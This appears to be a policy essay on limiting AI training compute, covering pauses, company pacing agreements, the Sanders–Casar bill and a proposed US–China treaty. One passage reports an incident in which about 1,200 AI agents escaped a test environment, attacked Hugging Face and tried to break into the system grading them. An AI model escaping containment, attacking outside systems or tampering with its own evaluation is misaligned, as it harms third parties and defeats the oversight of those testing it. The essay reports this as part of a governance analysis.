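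Counting future people changes the answer because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would harm them comparatively little. Bostrom (2003) argued that, from this point of view, even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. Carlsmith calls leaving future people out a glaring moral omission. Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. His 97% therefore depends on one moral assumption and a very optimistic view of medicine, and it is a poor guide to how much risk a government should accept.

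His most useful result for compute caps is about when to slow down. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. A cap on training compute today would do nearly the opposite, adding time when safety research has less to work with. But his plan depends on being able to stop at the right moment. If companies could not agree to pause, or if thieves had already copied the model, the time saved earlier would be of no use.

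## Limits by one country, by agreement among companies, or by treaty

A government or company that could stop at the right moment would still have to worry about those that kept going. This worry is the basis of the race argument, which has three premises:

- Rivals will not stop.
- They will catch up during the pause and take the lead.
- Their lead would be worse than the danger that the pause avoids.

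The argument has very different force against a pause by one country, an agreement among companies and a treaty.

### Testing the race argument

If the United States paused alone, China would probably continue. Its developers have kept building models through four years of chip controls, and an American law would not bind them. They are only months behind, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

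If American developers paused, Chinese developers would find it harder to overtake them than to catch up. They learn partly from American models, which would stop improving, and they would still be short of chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the frontier much after catching up, and thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down.

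Abiri challenges the race argument by questioning how much countries gain from moving faster. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. By February 2025, the lead had fallen to 1.7%, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri concludes that countries that give up safety rules to move faster accept lasting risks for a lead of a few months.

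These percentages exaggerate how much the gap closed, since it has been fairly steady when measured in months. But a lead of about seven months is still short, so Abiri's main point holds. A short lead is also a problem for supporters of a pause, because a leader that paused could quickly lose it. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if the leader reached the point where AI speeds up its own development. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify racing if it brought decisive military or strategic benefits.

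Abiri also argues that safety rules slow developers very little. That is plausible for disclosure and testing, but a compute cap slows developers by design, so the article is a better defence of thresholds than of caps.

The third premise involves a comparison. Racing is better than pausing if:

rise in rival's chance of leading × harm of rival's lead > fall in chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe

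Suppose that a pause by one country raises its rival's chance of leading by 50 percentage points but lowers the chance of human extinction by only two, because the rival still builds the same dangerous system. Racing is then better than pausing if the rival's lead would be more than 4% as bad as extinction. Now suppose that both countries pause under a treaty, which lowers the chance of extinction by ten points, and that the possibility of cheating raises the rival's chance of leading by two. Racing is then better only if the rival's lead would be more than five times as bad as extinction. No outcome is that bad, so the treaty is better than racing.

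These numbers are invented, but they show why the race argument is strong against a pause by one country and weak against a treaty that both sides can check. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on whether such a treaty is possible.

### A ban in one country

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligence in the United States, and would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Developers would then need a federal charter, and federal approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to surrender their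 technology for destruction. Casar said people would not lose access to ChatGPT.

The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the ban by AI capabilities and gives no limit in FLOP. The ban would cover systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. Casar said it would also cover AI that builds AI.

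A ban on capabilities targets the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but officials cannot test a model's capabilities before it is trained. They might also have trouble deciding which models the ban covers. The summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a lawyer could argue that some existing models already do.

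Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026). If it does not pass before a new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The race argument is the most serious objection to the bill. A new department would probably take longer than six months to hire experts and write rules, and Chinese developers could catch up in that time. The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. These measures would answer the objection only if other countries agreed quickly or the controls worked much better than they have so far.

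### Agreement among companies

Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does best by defecting. A company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI said in its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

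In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a solution in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because of an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

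Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this commitment lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

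Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and two kinds of limit. The first would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. The second would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this second limit to a compute cap. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them.

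In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

Compute is still a secondary part of Anthropic's proposals. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls on China and restrict its remote access to data centres. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic also proposed using compute thresholds to decide which developers must report and undergo audits, and later replacing them with thresholds based on capability.

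OpenAI's leaders also support slowing down but would give the government a smaller role. In September, Sam Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before large reinforcement learning runs. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would measure progress partly by perplexity.

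Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal named no first limit, no one to verify compliance and no penalty for exceeding the limit. OpenAI had complained that it paused training in September without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and an agreement with no verifier would leave it with the same problem.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the same problem in June.

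Altman is probably right that much of the work can start without an antitrust exemption. A company can hire auditors or delay its own model without making an agreement with a competitor. But OpenAI's November proposal that companies agree on a maximum capability is much closer to what antitrust lawyers worry about. A statute would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit have not made an agreement with each other.

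### Too weak, or too convenient

Some critics think these proposals do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain companies in practice. He expects that a company could easily game a risk report, and he reports that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Tech Trenches similarly complains that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work exempt from its own 14-day waiting period.

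Other critics think the proposals serve Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut others out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of stoking fears that hurt his competitors. Decades ago, the economist George Stigler made the more general argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

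Amodei's legislation would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the charge of self-interest, although a start-up would lose the exemption as it approached the frontier. The charge fits his China policy better, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. Support from other American chief executives doesn't rule out self-interest, since a slowdown could benefit all of them. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce risk, and the waiting period would apply to Anthropic too. The suspicion of self-interest is a good reason to have public officials, rather than the companies, set the thresholds.

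The proposals differ in what they limit as well as in whom they cover.

| Proposal | Who must comply | What it limits | Compute cap? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Everyone in the US | Superintelligence and other dangerous capabilities; advanced development during the pause | None announced | New federal department |
| Amodei's legislation | Leading companies in the US | Use of new models to build successors; capability without matching safety | No | Congress and an expert agency |
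| OpenAI's standards | Companies that agree | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | No | The companies |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Member countries, with pressure on the rest | Training runs, chips and AI research | Yes | A council led by the US and China |

### How the treaty would work

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems. Their draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for those from 10^22 FLOP, and limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. The last limit matters because many models from before the treaty already exceed 10^24 FLOP.

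The separate limit leaves room for ordinary adaptation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the usual formula gives:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^10 tokens

A hospital could therefore train the model on up to about 4 billion tokens of medical records without approval, and on up to 41 billion with it. A company could use the same allowance for reinforcement learning, so inspectors would have to check the kind of training as well as the amount.

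The draft closes some other loopholes through its definitions. Developers must count operations in the format they used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they cannot lower the total by using fewer digits. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites applies to memory as well as computing power. Chips count as one group if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work together on a job, so three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building.

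Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed cap ineffective, so the treaty would also restrict research into them. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars. This part of the treaty would still restrict innovation more directly than the compute cap, because it would forbid some experiments no matter how few chips they used.

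Members would deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then go as far as disrupting the project. The treaty is weakest against a member that leaves openly, because countries keep their chips, and one with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run a hundred times larger than the cap in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Destroying the chips and the means of making them could give other countries a decade to react, but people would also lose the use of existing AI.

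*Keep the Future Human* proposes a different design, in which the chips themselves would report their computing use to both the home country and an international agency. That would need fewer inspectors, but it depends on tamper-evident meters that are still years away.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would join

Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting a cap. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, and he rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Abiri reports that American officials have opposed strict international caps, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. China endorses general principles of responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, but its only binding commitment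 is to meet again.

China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the state-backed Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers. The objection had a real basis, because Amodei had asked China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept its chip controls. The reaction is therefore weak evidence about how China would respond to a treaty with equal terms.

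The treaty would treat the United States and China alike, so the United States would give up its lead. China might find this easier to accept than the United States would. But no Chinese official has said so, and China would have to admit inspectors and limit its own companies.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of two countries deciding whether to race or pause. Depending on the assumptions, both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. There is less room for an agreement the more each side believes that the winner takes everything. In the model, a follower stops sprinting if it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous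 incidents with Beijing would help more than export controls. In practice, though, a chip shortage does limit how fast a follower can sprint.

Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not itself limit compute, but it would give each government more reason to believe the other's warnings.

How much further a treaty could go would depend on how well countries could verify compliance. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. Amodei cites the SALT agreements, which limited nuclear missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks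 the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. A compute cap falls between the two in how hard it is to verify, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing.

### The power to switch computing off

An authority that could stop dangerous training could also use its power for other purposes. It would know where the world's AI chips were, decide who could use them and keep track of leading researchers. Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan gives officials a kill switch but does nothing to align their goals with the public interest, and this objection applies even more to a treaty.

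Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Altman, whose company is among the most likely to build one, also warns against letting a single country or laboratory gather so much power.

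The draft has several safeguards. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body that runs the system. The head of that body would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the council could dismiss them. In an emergency the head could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues also recommend defining the authority's powers narrowly and making its work transparent.

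These safeguards protect the United States and China from each other much better than they protect anyone else. Other countries would have no vote unless the council admitted them, and a veto wouldn't protect citizens if both governments wanted to misuse the system. The vetoes could also weaken enforcement, because the council has to approve surprise inspections. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

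An automatic end date for the treaty would limit abuse, but it would also release unused chips all at once, which critics of caps fear. Regular votes on whether to renew the treaty, with the limits rising gradually if a vote failed, would reduce both problems.

Whether the authority would be more dangerous than what it prevents depends on how likely superintelligence is in the near future. Someone who expects it within a few years has to weigh the authority's power against the concentration of power it is meant to prevent. But people who think superintelligence is many decades away have good reason to reject the treaty, because the authority would have the power to monitor computing from the start, while the danger might not appear for a long time.

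### Building the capacity first

A middle position is that governments should prepare to limit compute but not limit it yet. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because they accept that the political will for a cap does not exist.

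Much of the preparation would be useful whichever kind of limit governments chose, even if they chose none. A register of large chip clusters would help enforce export controls now and a treaty later. Evaluators inside companies could check that the companies observe a waiting period, whether voluntary or legally required. Trial inspections between the United States and China would show whether each side could verify the other's compliance without learning its secrets. None of this stops anyone from training a model, so the usual objections about lost research and a lost lead mostly don't apply.

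Supporters of an immediate cap reply, as Barnett does, that a clear warning may come only after a dangerous model exists. Opponents worry that once officials have a register and an off-switch, they will find reasons to use them.

Legislatures could partly address the second worry by funding a register and inspectors now to count chips, which would not give them the ability to turn chips off, and requiring a separate vote before anyone imposed a cap or installed remote off-switches. The first worry is harder to answer, because preparation shortens the time between a warning and a limit only if a warning comes and governments act on it.
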